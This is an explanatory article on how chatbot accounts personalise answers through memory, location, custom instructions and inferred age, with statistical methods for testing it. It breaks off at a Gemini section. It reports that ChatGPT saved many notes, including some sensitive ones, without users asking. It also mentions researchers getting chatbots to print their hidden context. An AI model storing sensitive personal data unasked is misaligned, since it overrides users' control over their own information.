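# How logged-in chatbot accounts personalise answers, and how to test for it

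## What a chatbot receives besides the question

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are chatbots. Each is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and writes a continuation of it, and adds a chat window, user accounts and a set of tools. When someone types a question, the product sends it to the model along with the provider's own instructions. It may also include material tied to that person's account, such as stored preferences, notes from earlier chats, a location or an inferred age. All the text the model receives when it writes an answer is called the context.

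Two people who type the same words can therefore get different answers without seeing why. Their accounts may be the cause, but the product may also have given them different models or filters, and a language model's answers vary from one run to the next anyway. Most of the difficulty in studying personalised answers is telling these causes apart.

### Nothing stays in the model

Answering a question does not change a language model's parameters, the numbers set during training. The next call starts from those same numbers and whatever text is in the new context. This is easiest to see in the API, the programming interface developers use to query a model without the consumer product around it. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each text request as independent and stateless, and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation every time. To ask the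 third question in a conversation, a program therefore sends the first two questions and their answers along with it.

A developer can write a reply that Claude never gave and include it in the conversation history as Claude's. The model continues from it because it has no other record of the conversation. Anthropic is testing an option in which its servers store the conversation outside the model for a few minutes, so the developer sends only the new messages.

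When a chatbot "remembers" that a user is vegetarian, the product has stored that information and put it into the context before the model began to write.

### The layers of a request

Providers document some of what they send to the chatbot, and some of the rest is known from users who got a chatbot to print its own context. The security researcher Johann Rehberger did this with ChatGPT in 2025 and checked the result on two accounts (*How ChatGPT Remembers You*, Embrace The Red). Such printouts can be wrong, and one of Rehberger's listed three "memory-wipe events" that had never happened. The order of the layers in the context is also uncertain. Rehberger found account and device data at the end, while Manthan Gupta's reconstruction, summarised in DeepakNess's *How ChatGPT stores memories about you*, puts session data before memory. The description below follows Gupta's order and adds custom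 instructions before memory.

A chatbot first receives the system prompt, the instructions and information that the provider places before the user's message, normally out of sight. Claude's apps begin every conversation with one, which, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, includes facts about Anthropic's current models and encourages certain behaviour. For each current model, Anthropic publishes only one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. The ChatGPT prompt that Rehberger saw included the date, rules about tone and a list of tools. The system prompt is mostly the same for everyone, and logging out does not remove it.

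A chatbot also receives account and session data. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) got ChatGPT to print twelve lines of it. They gave his country, device, local hour, account age (237 weeks), subscription plan and account name, along with the average length of his messages and a count of messages with "good interaction quality". On the web, Embrace The Red found seventeen such lines, including one that recorded the use of dark mode. The plan, name and usage figures require a login, but a product can read the country, device and hour from the connection and browser without one.

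A chatbot can still estimate a user's location after they log out. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may estimate a user's general area from their IP address, the number that identifies their internet connection, and people can search the web without signing in. A VPN, which routes traffic through another place, can change this estimate. If someone in San Francisco asks for good restaurants nearby, ChatGPT may search for top restaurants in San Francisco. If its saved memories also record that the person is vegan, it may search for vegan restaurants there.

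The details vary by product. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* states that Gemini always collects location data, by default from the IP address or from the home or work address in the user's Google Account. Logging in can therefore change the location it collects. Claude may use a city or region for features such as web search. Users can turn this off, but Anthropic's *Does Claude use my location?* says that a coarser location check for security stays on. DuckDuckGo's *What information does Duck.ai share with model providers?* says that Duck.ai, which passes questions on to other companies' models, attaches the date, the time zone and the preferred units. OpenAI uses cookies to keep some preferences across visits even when people are not logged in.

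Two examples from Willison's blog show how easily one layer can be mistaken for another. In November 2024 Willison typed "weather" and got the forecast for Half Moon Bay, California, apparently because OpenAI uses IP addresses. An answer that names the user's town this way may not require an account. A few months later Willison asked ChatGPT to dress a dog in a pelican costume, and the picture included a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay". This time the likely source was memory, because ChatGPT's explanation referred to earlier mentions of the town and its stored profile contained it.

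ChatGPT also predicts whether the user is under 18 from signals such as general topics of conversation, times of use and how long the account has existed, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. If it places an account in the teenage category, it may reduce content such as graphic violence or romantic roleplay. Users can see their category in the account settings. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the model receives the category as text or whether filters around the model apply it.

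Custom instructions are text that a user saves in the settings about themselves or the answers they want. They require a login and are the easiest account layer to inspect, because the user wrote them. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT*, they also appear in the data export, and edits affect only future conversations.

Memory also depends on the login. It can consist of saved memories, which are separate stored notes about the user, and chat-history memory, which the system draws from past chats. The user can inspect some of it. Gemini lets eligible users view, edit and delete a memory summary. ChatGPT also has a summary and may list sources under an answer, but according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary can omit details and the list may not show every factor. Asking the model to print everything can reveal more, but the output can be inaccurate. Embrace The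 Red reported that ChatGPT sometimes moved items from other sections into its list of saved memories.

The current chat comes last, and the user can scroll back through it. Researchers usually minimise this layer by using a one-shot session, a new chat in which they send one prompt and read one answer.

### What counts as personalisation

User-specific context is the part of the context that depends on who is logged in. Write *x* for the prompt and *u* for the user-specific context. There is personalisation for prompt *x* if

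P(answer | *x*, *u*) ≠ P(answer | *x*, no *u*),

where the model, the system prompt, the tools and everything else about the request are the same on both sides. P(answer | ...) stands for the whole distribution: every answer the model might give, each with its probability.

The requirement that everything else be equal excludes some differences that a user might well blame on the account. Since October 2026, ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans have used GPT-6 Sol in ordinary chats, while the Free and Go plans use GPT-6 Luna, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. If someone on Plus and someone on Free get different answers, it may be because different models wrote them. Such a difference belongs to the product, because it comes from the plan and not from any text about the user.

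The definition also applies to one prompt at a time. ChatGPT searches a user's history only when relevant context seems likely to help. Since April 2026, it can also answer some common factual questions with a ready "fast answer" that ignores past chats and memory. Finding no personalisation in answers about the Super Bowl is therefore little evidence of how ChatGPT will answer "What should I have for lunch?" OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* gives that question as an example where a remembered taste for Thai food could matter.

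### Why two different answers prove little

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. When the temperature is above zero, the software draws at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different text.

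Suppose a chatbot with no user-specific context is asked for one introductory book on economics, and it names book A 60% of the time and book B 40% of the time. Two fresh sessions then disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Now suppose one user's memory raises the share of book A to 80%. This is real personalisation, yet the user's answer differs from a fresh one with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44, which is slightly less often than two fresh answers differ from each other. A single pair of answers, matching or not, therefore gives almost no information about the underlying distributions.

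A tester first needs to know the noise floor, which is how much answers differ when the same prompt is repeated under the same conditions. *LLMbench* (2026) presents a tool for comparing model outputs, including a mode that sends one prompt to one model between three and twenty times and shows how much each pair of answers overlaps. The tool can also make small changes to a prompt. In one demonstration, the answer to a prompt with an added full stop had only 33% overlap with the original answer. This figure means little unless it is compared with the overlap between repeats of the unchanged prompt.

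Answers can vary a lot even when the prompt is identical. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts and measured similarity by the Jaccard index, the share of all the words in two answers that appear in both. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new answer, and average similarity fell below 0.52. Even at temperature zero, where the software should always take the most probable token, about 24% of GPT-4o mini's runs gave distinct outputs. These are older, small models, so the numbers do not carry over to current chatbots, but the cause of the variation at temperature zero is fairly general. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) explains that tiny rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen, and everything after that token may then change.

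The baseline variation in answers also depends on the question. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that computational variation hardly affects tokens whose probability is near 0 or 1, and matters most for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Answers to a question with one well-known answer should therefore vary less than answers to a request for advice. This makes personalisation harder to test, because open questions are also where a user's tastes are likely to affect the answer.

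How much a chatbot's answers vary between runs depends on what is measured. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), three runs of GPT-5 on the same task all had success rates close to 96%. For 33 of 43 requirements, each run produced the same number of valid test cases, though the cases themselves could differ. Comparing their wording would have shown variation that comparing scores missed. With models like GPT-5, which don't let users set the temperature, the only option is to repeat the prompt and see how much the answers vary.

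### Shuffling the labels

Once a tester has several answers from a logged-in account and several from fresh sessions, a permutation test can check whether the gap between the two groups is larger than chance would produce. For example, if book A appears in eight of ten logged-in answers and three of ten fresh ones, the gap is five answers.

If the account makes no difference, the labels "logged-in" and "fresh" are arbitrary. So the tester writes the twenty answers on cards, shuffles them, deals ten into a "logged-in" pile and ten into a "fresh" pile, and counts again. A computer can do this thousands of times. The share of shuffles with a gap of at least five, in either direction, shows how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. Here it is about 7%, so eight against three is weaker evidence than it might seem. With twenty answers on each side and the same proportions, that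 share would drop to about 0.4%.

The test works just as well with other measures, such as the length of an answer or how often it praises the user. It requires that the labels would be interchangeable if the account had no effect. If all the logged-in answers date from Monday and all the fresh ones from Tuesday, and the provider updated the model overnight, the test will show a difference unrelated to the account. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* by preparing their sessions in parallel and releasing each prompt to all of them within seconds.

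### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

A permutation test can show that two conditions differ, but what the difference means depends on which conditions were compared. The table shows what a one-shot request typically contains in each condition. Here, a fresh session means a clean browser with either no account or a new, empty one.

| Layer | Logged in, memory on | Logged in, memory off | Fresh session | API |
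|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's system prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, unless the developer supplies one |
| Plan, account name, usage data | The user's | Possibly the user's | None, or those of an empty account | No |
| Rough location and device | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only what the developer sends |
| Custom instructions | If the user wrote any | Often still there unless cleared | No | No |
| Memory | Yes | No, apart from rare safety uses | No | No |

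Switching memory on and off within one account comes closest to isolating memory, because the plan and the device stay the same. Even with personalisation disabled, however, OpenAI reserves the right to use limited context from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations. Wang and colleagues also warn that a platform might respond to signals that no memory setting controls, such as session tokens or a browser's technical fingerprint. A temporary chat, which stays out of the history, can be personalised or not. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes a choice between "Personalized" and "Unpersonalized" that the user makes before the first message.

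A long-used account and a fresh logged-out session differ in more than memory. The logged-out session also lacks the account's custom instructions and age category, and it may use a different model if the account has a paid plan. Logged-out visitors may face different rules too. When OpenAI first opened ChatGPT to people without accounts in April 2024, it blocked a wider range of prompts for them, as Willison noted at the time. A new account on the same plan is usually a better baseline, since OpenAI keeps chats, memory and settings separate for each account.

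The API is the least like what a user sees, because it leaves out the account, the provider's usual system prompt and much of the rest of the product. Wang and colleagues found that chat interfaces gave measurably different results from the API even with memory and chat history turned off. Comparing a personal ChatGPT account with an API call changes both the user-specific context and the product, so any difference can't be assumed to come from memory alone.

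## How ChatGPT remembers its users

OpenAI has built ChatGPT's memory in three stages. In April 2024 the chatbot began saving short notes about its users. A year later it began drawing on their past chats as well, and in June 2026 OpenAI rebuilt the system around a background process that keeps revising what it has stored. Some users can still switch back to the old list of notes. Most outside evidence about what ChatGPT stores comes from the first two stages.

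### Notes saved during a chat

ChatGPT saves memories during a conversation. If a user asks it to remember a trip to Singapore in July, the model calls a tool named "bio" and passes it a sentence about the trip. The product stores the sentence separately from the chat and adds it to the context of later chats. In printouts Rehberger published on Embrace The Red in 2025, these memories appeared in the system prompt as a numbered list with dates.

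OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT stores its notes about users separately from their chats, so deleting a chat does not delete a note that came from it. Users can read the notes in their settings, delete individual ones or stop ChatGPT from using the notes at all.

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced the 2026 system, describes the weaknesses of the notes. The model wrote them only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. They also went out of date. For example, a note about going to Singapore in July would be unchanged in August.

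The list of saved memories could also fill up. According to OpenAI's release notes, ChatGPT began ranking saved memories for Plus and Pro users in October 2025. It prioritises recent details and frequent topics, and moves the rest into the background. Users can see and change which memories have priority. A saved memory may therefore have little effect on answers.

### Who writes the notes, and what they contain

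OpenAI gives a direct request as its example of a strong cue, but ChatGPT seems to save most notes without such a request. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people recruited through the platform Prolific. The participants donated data they had obtained under the GDPR, the EU data protection law that lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. All had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. About a third lived in the United States, and most of the others lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain.

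The bio tool leaves a confirmation in the history whenever it stores something. The researchers searched for these confirmations and traced each one to the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 participants.

The researchers searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "store", "save" and "forget" to see who had started each entry. Users made such requests in only 84 messages, or 4%, so the study attributes the other 96% of entries to ChatGPT. In one example, a user typed "I prefer work life balance" and ChatGPT saved it.

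A keyword search can miss a request such as "From now on, call me Sam" and wrongly count a question about how to save money because it contains "save". The paper lists English search terms, but 30 of the 65 participants with entries wrote mainly in other languages, so the search missed their requests if it didn't also use translations. Even so, the finding that ChatGPT creates most entries without being asked is probably correct, because requests would have to be about twelve times as common as the search indicates to account for half the entries.

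The researchers then had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, label what the entries contained. It labelled 28% of them as containing personal data, as the GDPR defines it, and 7% as containing data from the law's specially protected categories, such as health or religion. Among participants, 54% had at least one entry in a protected category, and 35% had at least one about health.

OpenAI's stated policy is that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asks. About 143 of the 2,050 entries (7 per cent) were sensitive, but the keyword search found only 84 requests to store information of any kind. Even if all 84 requests had concerned sensitive information, around 60 sensitive entries would have been stored without a request.

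These labels are rough. On a sample of 100 entries, two of the researchers agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time. The 28% also depends on how narrowly GPT-4o applied the GDPR's definition of personal data, which, read literally, covers almost any fact stored about an identifiable person.

The researchers also found psychological information in 52% of entries, though it was often not intimate. Their categories came from work on theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people think and feel, and included emotions, intentions, beliefs and desires. Desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals, appeared in 73% of the psychological entries. A note that someone likes a band would count. Other entries were plainly personal, such as one recording that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family. GPT-4o's labels for psychological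 information matched the researchers' own 93% of the time.

The paper's abstract reports that 84% of the notes are directly grounded in what the user had said, but the paper defines this figure as the average share of a note's words that also appear in a comparison text. The average is 47% when that text is only the message that triggered the note, and 63% when it also includes the user's earlier messages in the same conversation. It reaches 84% only with the full history, which includes notes that ChatGPT itself wrote earlier. Longer texts will contain more of a note's words by chance, so the 84% probably overstates how closely the notes follow what the user said.

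A second check is more informative. GPT-4o rated how well each note followed from the full history:

| Rating | Share of notes |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

Some of the notes in the last row may be correct, because GPT-4o could not see files users had uploaded. In a related check that used only the latest message, GPT-4o rejected a user's name that ChatGPT had probably read in an attached file. In one weakly supported note, ChatGPT recorded that a user liked Nirvana after the user asked for similar bands. The user might have been asking for a friend, so the note could be wrong, yet it can affect every later chat.

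Dash and colleagues also tried rewording questions to reveal less about the person asking. They changed "I really need to quit smoking cannabis", for example, to a question about strategies for quitting. They tested this on 36 questions, and two of the researchers judged that the answers stayed useful about nine times out of ten. An impersonal question can therefore often get much the same answer, but the researchers did not check whether ChatGPT would then save less about the user.

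The study had few participants, and its results may not hold for users elsewhere in the world. It covers only notes saved through the bio tool, not the profile that ChatGPT has built from past chats since April 2025.

### The profile from past chats

On 10 April 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could refer to all of a user's past chats. Plus and Pro subscribers got the feature first. In June, free users got a version that used recent conversations, and those in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland had to opt in.

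OpenAI now describes this feature as the first version of "dreaming", its name for a background process that reads past chats and writes memories from them. The process can pick up facts that users mention in conversation without asking ChatGPT to remember them. Users could switch the feature off, but at first there was no page where they could read the memories it had written.

Some users therefore got ChatGPT to print it. What follows is a snapshot from spring 2025, and such printouts can contain invented details. Apart from the saved memories and the account data, Rehberger's printouts on Embrace The Red contained four blocks of text:

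- **Response preferences** described how the user seemed to like answers. Rehberger's main account had 15 entries, one of which noted frequent requests for structured formats such as XML.
- **Past topics** summarised long-running interests. There were eight summaries, some covering chats from as early as 2023.
- **User insights** listed facts such as the user's name, profession and city.
- **Recent conversations** covered about 40 of the latest chats. Each entry had a time, a short title and everything the user had typed, but none of ChatGPT's replies.

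Many entries in the first three blocks ended with a confidence rating, but Rehberger never saw any rating except "high".

ChatGPT seemed to receive the same profile at the start of every new chat, whatever the question, so a detail from an old chat could reach a new one only if the background process had written it into the profile. Rehberger had expected ChatGPT to search old chats for material relevant to each question. He tested this by asking three times about specific topics he had discussed only once, about a year earlier, and ChatGPT had no record of them.

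If a researcher fills a new account with chats one day and tests it the next, ChatGPT would have the recent messages but might not have the summaries yet. Rehberger had barely used his second account until three or four weeks earlier, and its insights block contained only the words "Nothing yet."

Willison's profile was much fuller. It described his programming interests in detail and recorded that he lived in Half Moon Bay, liked cooking and was especially fond of pelicans. It also noted that he sometimes asked ChatGPT to play characters such as a dramatic pelican or a walrus with a Russian accent. Willison had worried that silly chats like these would carry too much weight, but after reading the profile he thought ChatGPT's choices about what to keep were fairly sensible.

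Even a sensible profile can affect answers where it isn't relevant. ChatGPT added a Half Moon Bay sign to a picture of Willison's dog, though he hadn't asked for one. The printout is evidence that the location came from memory, because its account data placed Willison only in the United States, while its insights block named the town. When he asked ChatGPT to remove the sign, the new picture stayed closer to his original photo.

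Memory also spoiled one of Willison's experiments. He had given ChatGPT an ambiguous photo of his neighbourhood to see whether it could work out where he had taken it. He then realised that it could have got the answer from his earlier chats rather than the photo, and had to start again.

Parts of this description are now out of date. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could more reliably find specific details in past chats for Plus and Pro users, so Rehberger's failed searches no longer show what it can do. In May, ChatGPT began to use these users' saved files and connected Gmail accounts, where available. The May update also introduced the list of sources under an answer.

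### The 2026 rebuild

On 4 June 2026, OpenAI began to roll out a new version of dreaming, starting with Plus and Pro users in the United States. The 2025 version supplemented saved memories, but OpenAI admits that it was never good enough to replace them. The new version can work without them. It combines information from many conversations into what OpenAI calls a memory state, and updates that state as time passes. For example, a note that someone is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that they went there.

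The announcement gives an example of what happens without such revision. A user who has returned home to California asks for takeaway food still available "tonight". The older kind of memory still places the user in Singapore, so ChatGPT gives the time as 5:19 on Sunday morning and recommends all-night restaurants there, although it is Saturday afternoon in California. With the new memory, ChatGPT suggests places near the user's home that are open on Saturday evening.

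OpenAI does not specify how often the background process runs or exactly what text it passes to a new chat. Users can see a summary of ChatGPT's memory on a settings page, where they can correct it or tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up and when. According to OpenAI's memory FAQ, the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. A fact missing from the summary may still affect an answer.

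OpenAI planned to extend the change to free users and other countries over the following weeks, after cutting the computing power needed to serve free users to about a fifth of its previous level. In late October 2026, the FAQ still described both systems and, where available, a setting for switching between them. Two people with memory turned on may therefore be using different systems, so a test should record which one each account has.

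Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes*, which collects OpenAI's announcements, lists no change to the memory system between the end of October and 2 December 2026. But the model that uses the memory changed on 23 November, when GPT-6.2 began to reach ordinary chats on the paid plans. An account's answers before and after that date could therefore differ even if its memory stayed the same.

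### What OpenAI's own tests measure

OpenAI illustrates the new system with pairs of answers to the same prompt, one without memory and one with it. In one pair, the user asks what to buy in order to use TTL with "my underwater photography setup". With TTL, short for "through the lens", the camera measures the light that comes through its lens and sets the flash to match.

Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list: an underwater flash that supports TTL, a trigger or converter, the right cable and perhaps some parts for the camera's waterproof housing. The user has to work out which products are compatible with each other.

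With memory, ChatGPT begins its answer by naming the user's Sony A1 II camera in a Nauticam housing, Backscatter Mini Flash 3 and Inon Z-330 flashes. It recommends a particular trigger for the Backscatter flash and gives the product number. It adds that the Inon flashes need a different converter and that probably no single device provides TTL for both. It suggests prioritising the Backscatter flash because the user takes close-up pictures.

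One pair of answers usually proves little, but chance is a very unlikely explanation here because a fresh session would almost never name this exact combination of equipment. An unusual fact that appears in an answer but not in the prompt very likely came from somewhere else in the context, whereas a difference in tone or emphasis doesn't indicate its source.

The prompt also makes relevance easy to judge. The user mentions "my underwater photography setup" without describing it, so a good answer needs either memory or a follow-up question. The user could probably have got much the same answer by listing the equipment in the prompt.

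In another pair, memory mainly changes the advice rather than adding missing details. The user asks for help with a work trip to Singapore that has a few free days at the end. Without memory, ChatGPT plans several meals at hawker centres, the city's large halls of food stalls. With memory, it ranks hawker centres last among five suggestions because the user dislikes cramped seating, and it sets aside a day for wildlife parks. The answer mentions the seating, so the user can object. If ChatGPT hadn't given a reason, the user might not have known there was anything to object to.

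OpenAI turned examples like these into tests. One set of prompts requires ChatGPT to recall facts about the user, and an answer scores if it uses the relevant ones correctly. Another checks whether ChatGPT follows preferences, for instance by suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian. A third uses questions whose right answer changes as time passes. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* gives the scores:

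| What the test measures | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate over time | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The gains are large, but OpenAI does not say whether the same model answered the prompts in both years, so some of the improvement could come from a better model rather than better memory. Even the new system fails about one recall prompt in six, so if a tester plants a fact in an account and ChatGPT does not use it in one relevant answer, this is weak evidence that the fact is missing from memory.

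All three tests measure whether ChatGPT uses its memory when it should. None is designed to measure how often it brings up remembered facts where they do not belong. The preference test comes closest, because OpenAI's examples of preferences include an instruction not to mention a certain person again. But Willison had given no instruction about Half Moon Bay, and his unwanted sign would not count as a failure in any of the tests.

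To test whether stored facts leak into unrelated answers, a tester would need prompts to which those facts are irrelevant. The tester would count how often the facts appeared anyway and compare this with answers from an account that did not contain them. Using memory more often could improve a system's recall score but worsen its result on this test.

### What the controls remove

ChatGPT offers several ways to limit or delete what it remembers. Most leave something behind, as OpenAI's memory FAQ explains:

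| Action | Effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a chat | Removes the chat as a source | Any saved memory that came from it |
| Delete a saved memory | Stops later chats from using the note | The same fact in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Select "Don't mention this again" | Makes ChatGPT refer to the fact less | The original chat, file or email |
| Turn off reference to chat history | Schedules what ChatGPT learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
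| Select "Delete and turn off memory" | Deletes what the summary shows and turns memory off | The past chats |
| Disconnect an app | Ends ChatGPT's access to it | Past chats that already used its content |

Turning memory off and on again does not reset an account, because the past chats remain and ChatGPT may create new memories from them. To remove a fact completely, a user has to delete it everywhere it occurs, including archived chats and saved files. Archiving a chat is not a safe way to exclude it from a test, because the current FAQ lists archived chats among the places users need to clear. Willison had concluded in 2025 that archiving a chat would keep it from influencing later ones. Deletions can also take time to have an effect, so a test immediately afterwards is unreliable.

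Users can keep some chats separate from the rest, without deleting anything, by putting them in a project with its own memory. A project is a folder of related chats and files, and the memory setting has been available since August 2025. Chats in such a project can draw on each other but not on conversations or memories outside it, and chats outside it cannot draw on them. Since August 2026, users have also been able to apply this setting to many existing projects, though OpenAI warns that the change may take a few hours.

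### Account data that is not memory

Accounts can still differ when memory is off. Users can choose a standard personality for ChatGPT, such as "Friendly" or "Efficient", and adjust how warm or enthusiastic it is and how often it uses lists or emojis. These settings apply to every chat, so a logged-in account may give warmer answers because its owner changed a setting months ago and forgot about it.

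When ChatGPT is set to reference chat history, it may use the name on the account if it seems relevant, even if the user has never mentioned it in a chat. In studies of whether names affect answers, an invented user's name can therefore reach the model through the account as well as through the prompt.

Location can also become more precise after login. Since March 2026, users have been able to share their device's location, which may be as exact as a street address. The setting is off by default. OpenAI deletes the precise location after using it, but an answer that names nearby restaurants stays in the chat history. Later chats could then draw on that answer through memory, even if the user has stopped sharing their location.

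In the United States, users can also connect medical records and bank accounts. Since September 2026, ChatGPT has by default been able to use information from new health connections when relevant, without asking each time. Someone who has connected their lab results may therefore get a different answer to an ordinary question about diet, even if they had not mentioned those results in any earlier chat.

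### Inferred age

The age category is another account signal that users may not notice. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, the system considers the user's stated age along with signals such as when they are active. It can place an account in the teenage category even if the user gave an adult's date of birth.

Besides violence and romantic roleplay, the category affects how ChatGPT handles dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes unhealthy dieting, body shaming or extreme beauty standards, according to OpenAI's help page on age prediction. Two adults who ask the same question about losing weight might therefore get different answers if the system has mistaken one of them for a teenager. Teenage accounts also show no ads and may lack some features.

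The category probably affects answers through more than the filters around the model. OpenAI's earlier post *Building towards age prediction* refers to rules for how the model should behave with teenagers. OpenAI also tests its models on teenage safety. In its GPT-6.2 announcement, reproduced by Releasebot, it reported its largest gains on topics including emotional reliance and disordered eating.

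An age prediction can change while someone is using an account. If the system moves an adult into the teenage category, OpenAI sends an email and shows a prompt in ChatGPT. The user can then verify their age through Persona, an outside company that may ask for a live selfie, an identity document or both. Once Persona has verified the user's age, OpenAI stops predicting it for that account.

New accounts may be especially hard to classify by age because they have little history. OpenAI originally planned to give accounts with incomplete information the under-18 version by default. If the system still works this way, a researcher who compares a long-used adult account with a new, empty one could be comparing two age categories. The researcher can guard against this by recording each account's category at the start and end of the test.

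## How Claude, Gemini and other chatbots use account data

When OpenAI began giving ChatGPT a profile of each user in 2025, Claude still started each new chat with nothing from earlier ones and looked at old chats only if it ran a search. Anthropic has since added a stored memory to Claude, so results from the earlier design may not hold for the current product. Testers still need to distinguish stored profiles from searches of old chats, because the same test can detect one and miss the other.

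### A blank start and a search

Anthropic introduced Claude's search of past conversations in August 2025 for its Max, Team and Enterprise plans. According to BGR's *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations*, company spokesperson Ryan Donegan said Claude would not build a profile of the user and would search only when told to.

Shlok Khemani, who reverse-engineers chatbots, described the same design a month later, in an account that Willison quotes in *llm-memory* (2026). Claude had one tool that searched past conversations for relevant material and another that retrieved recent chats in chronological order. Both returned the original chat text rather than AI-written summaries. Willison confirmed the tools by asking Claude to list them. He liked that users could see in the conversation when Claude had consulted an old chat. He also described the model as deciding when to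 call the tools, so Claude may have been able to search old chats without being asked.

### Why a one-shot test can miss a search

Suppose a tester opens a new chat in a long-used account and asks for an introductory book on economics. If the product preloads a profile, the user's profession and interests are in the context from the start and can affect any answer, though the model may ignore them. If past chats are available only through search and the model doesn't search, nothing from them enters the context. The answer then comes from the same distribution as in an account with the same settings and no history.

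Write *s* for the probability that the model searches. Then

P(answer | account) = (1 − *s*) × P(answer | no history) + *s* × P(answer | search results).

If a chatbot searches a user's old chats in a fraction *s* of new chats, the history can't change the probability of any answer by more than *s*, whatever the old chats contain. Suppose the chatbot names book A 60% of the time without any history and 90% of the time with the relevant history in its context. If a preloaded profile always supplies that history, a tester would need about 30 answers from the account and 30 without any history to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. If the model instead searches for the history in only one chat out of ten, it names book A 63% of the time for the account, and the tester would need roughly 4,100 answers of each kind.

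A prompt that mentions "the book we discussed" makes Claude much more likely to search old chats, but a fresh session has no such book to find, so the two answers would differ for an uninteresting reason. It's easier to check whether Claude searched. If it shows no search in any of forty answers, the old chats did not reach those answers through search.

The search tool also depends on the plan. Free Claude accounts still lack it, so a new free account is a poor baseline for testing a paid one.

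### Claude's stored memory

In September 2025, Anthropic announced a second feature, which generated a memory from a user's chats, starting with Team and Enterprise plans. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Max and then Pro subscribers got it from October 2025, and free users from 2 March 2026. This memory was a summary that Claude updated every 24 hours and received at the start of every new chat outside a project, much like ChatGPT's profile. A small number of Team and Enterprise organisations still use it.

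On 10 July 2026, Anthropic replaced the daily summary with separate entries that Claude reads and updates during a conversation. Since 25 August, users have been able to read, edit and delete these entries as a list of topics.

Anthropic does not disclose whether the topics load into every new chat or whether Claude looks them up when they seem relevant. The phrase "reads and updates" in the release notes suggests a lookup, but Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes Claude as starting "from what it already knows about you", which suggests that they load every time. Claude could also load a short index and open individual topics as needed. Until this is known, testers should assume that stored topics can affect even a one-shot answer.

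The change in July also made repeated tests harder. Before, a new detail could take a day to reach other chats, but now it can reach the next one. If a tester sends the economics question twenty times with memory on, Claude may save the user's interest in economics after the first answer, and the other nineteen chats would then start from a different context. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes ways to pause memory or turn it off for one chat, but both stop Claude from using memory as well as adding to it. The tester therefore has to check the list of topics between runs and delete anything new.

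By default, Claude leaves topics such as health, race, religion, politics and gender identity out of the list. Users can change this, and Claude then shows a notice each time it saves such a topic. Claude does not save some other information, including criminal history and immigration status, even if the user asks it to. A researcher who mentions a religion in several chats and then finds no effect may have shown only that Claude didn't store it. On a paid plan, a search of the old chats could still find it.

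Even a new Claude account may contain information about its user, because Anthropic lets people import memories from other chatbots. The import tool is a prompt, which Willison reproduces. The user pastes it into the old chatbot, which then lists everything it has stored about them. Someone's first chat with Claude could therefore draw on notes that ChatGPT wrote.

### Memory off and incognito

Claude has two ways to run a single chat without memory, and they leave different things behind.

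In an incognito chat, Claude does not use existing memory or save the conversation to memory or chat history. But according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, it can still access the user's custom styles and personal preferences, which are Claude's form of custom instructions. If a user has asked for blunt answers in the settings, incognito answers may be blunt too.

Users can instead switch off memory in the menu beside the message box before they send the first message. Claude then neither uses memory nor searches past chats, but the chat stays in the history and a later chat can find it. Anthropic promises that Claude won't find incognito chats when it searches, but is less explicit about whether Claude can search other chats from an incognito chat.

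Deleting a chat doesn't delete the memories Claude formed from it. Resetting memory permanently deletes all of them, including those in projects. Claude's projects are less separate than ChatGPT projects with project-only memory. By default, a chat in a Claude project uses the account's general memory, and chats elsewhere can use what Claude learned in the project. Turning off "Use account memory" on the project's page keeps the project's memory separate from the account's.

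### Past chats in Gemini

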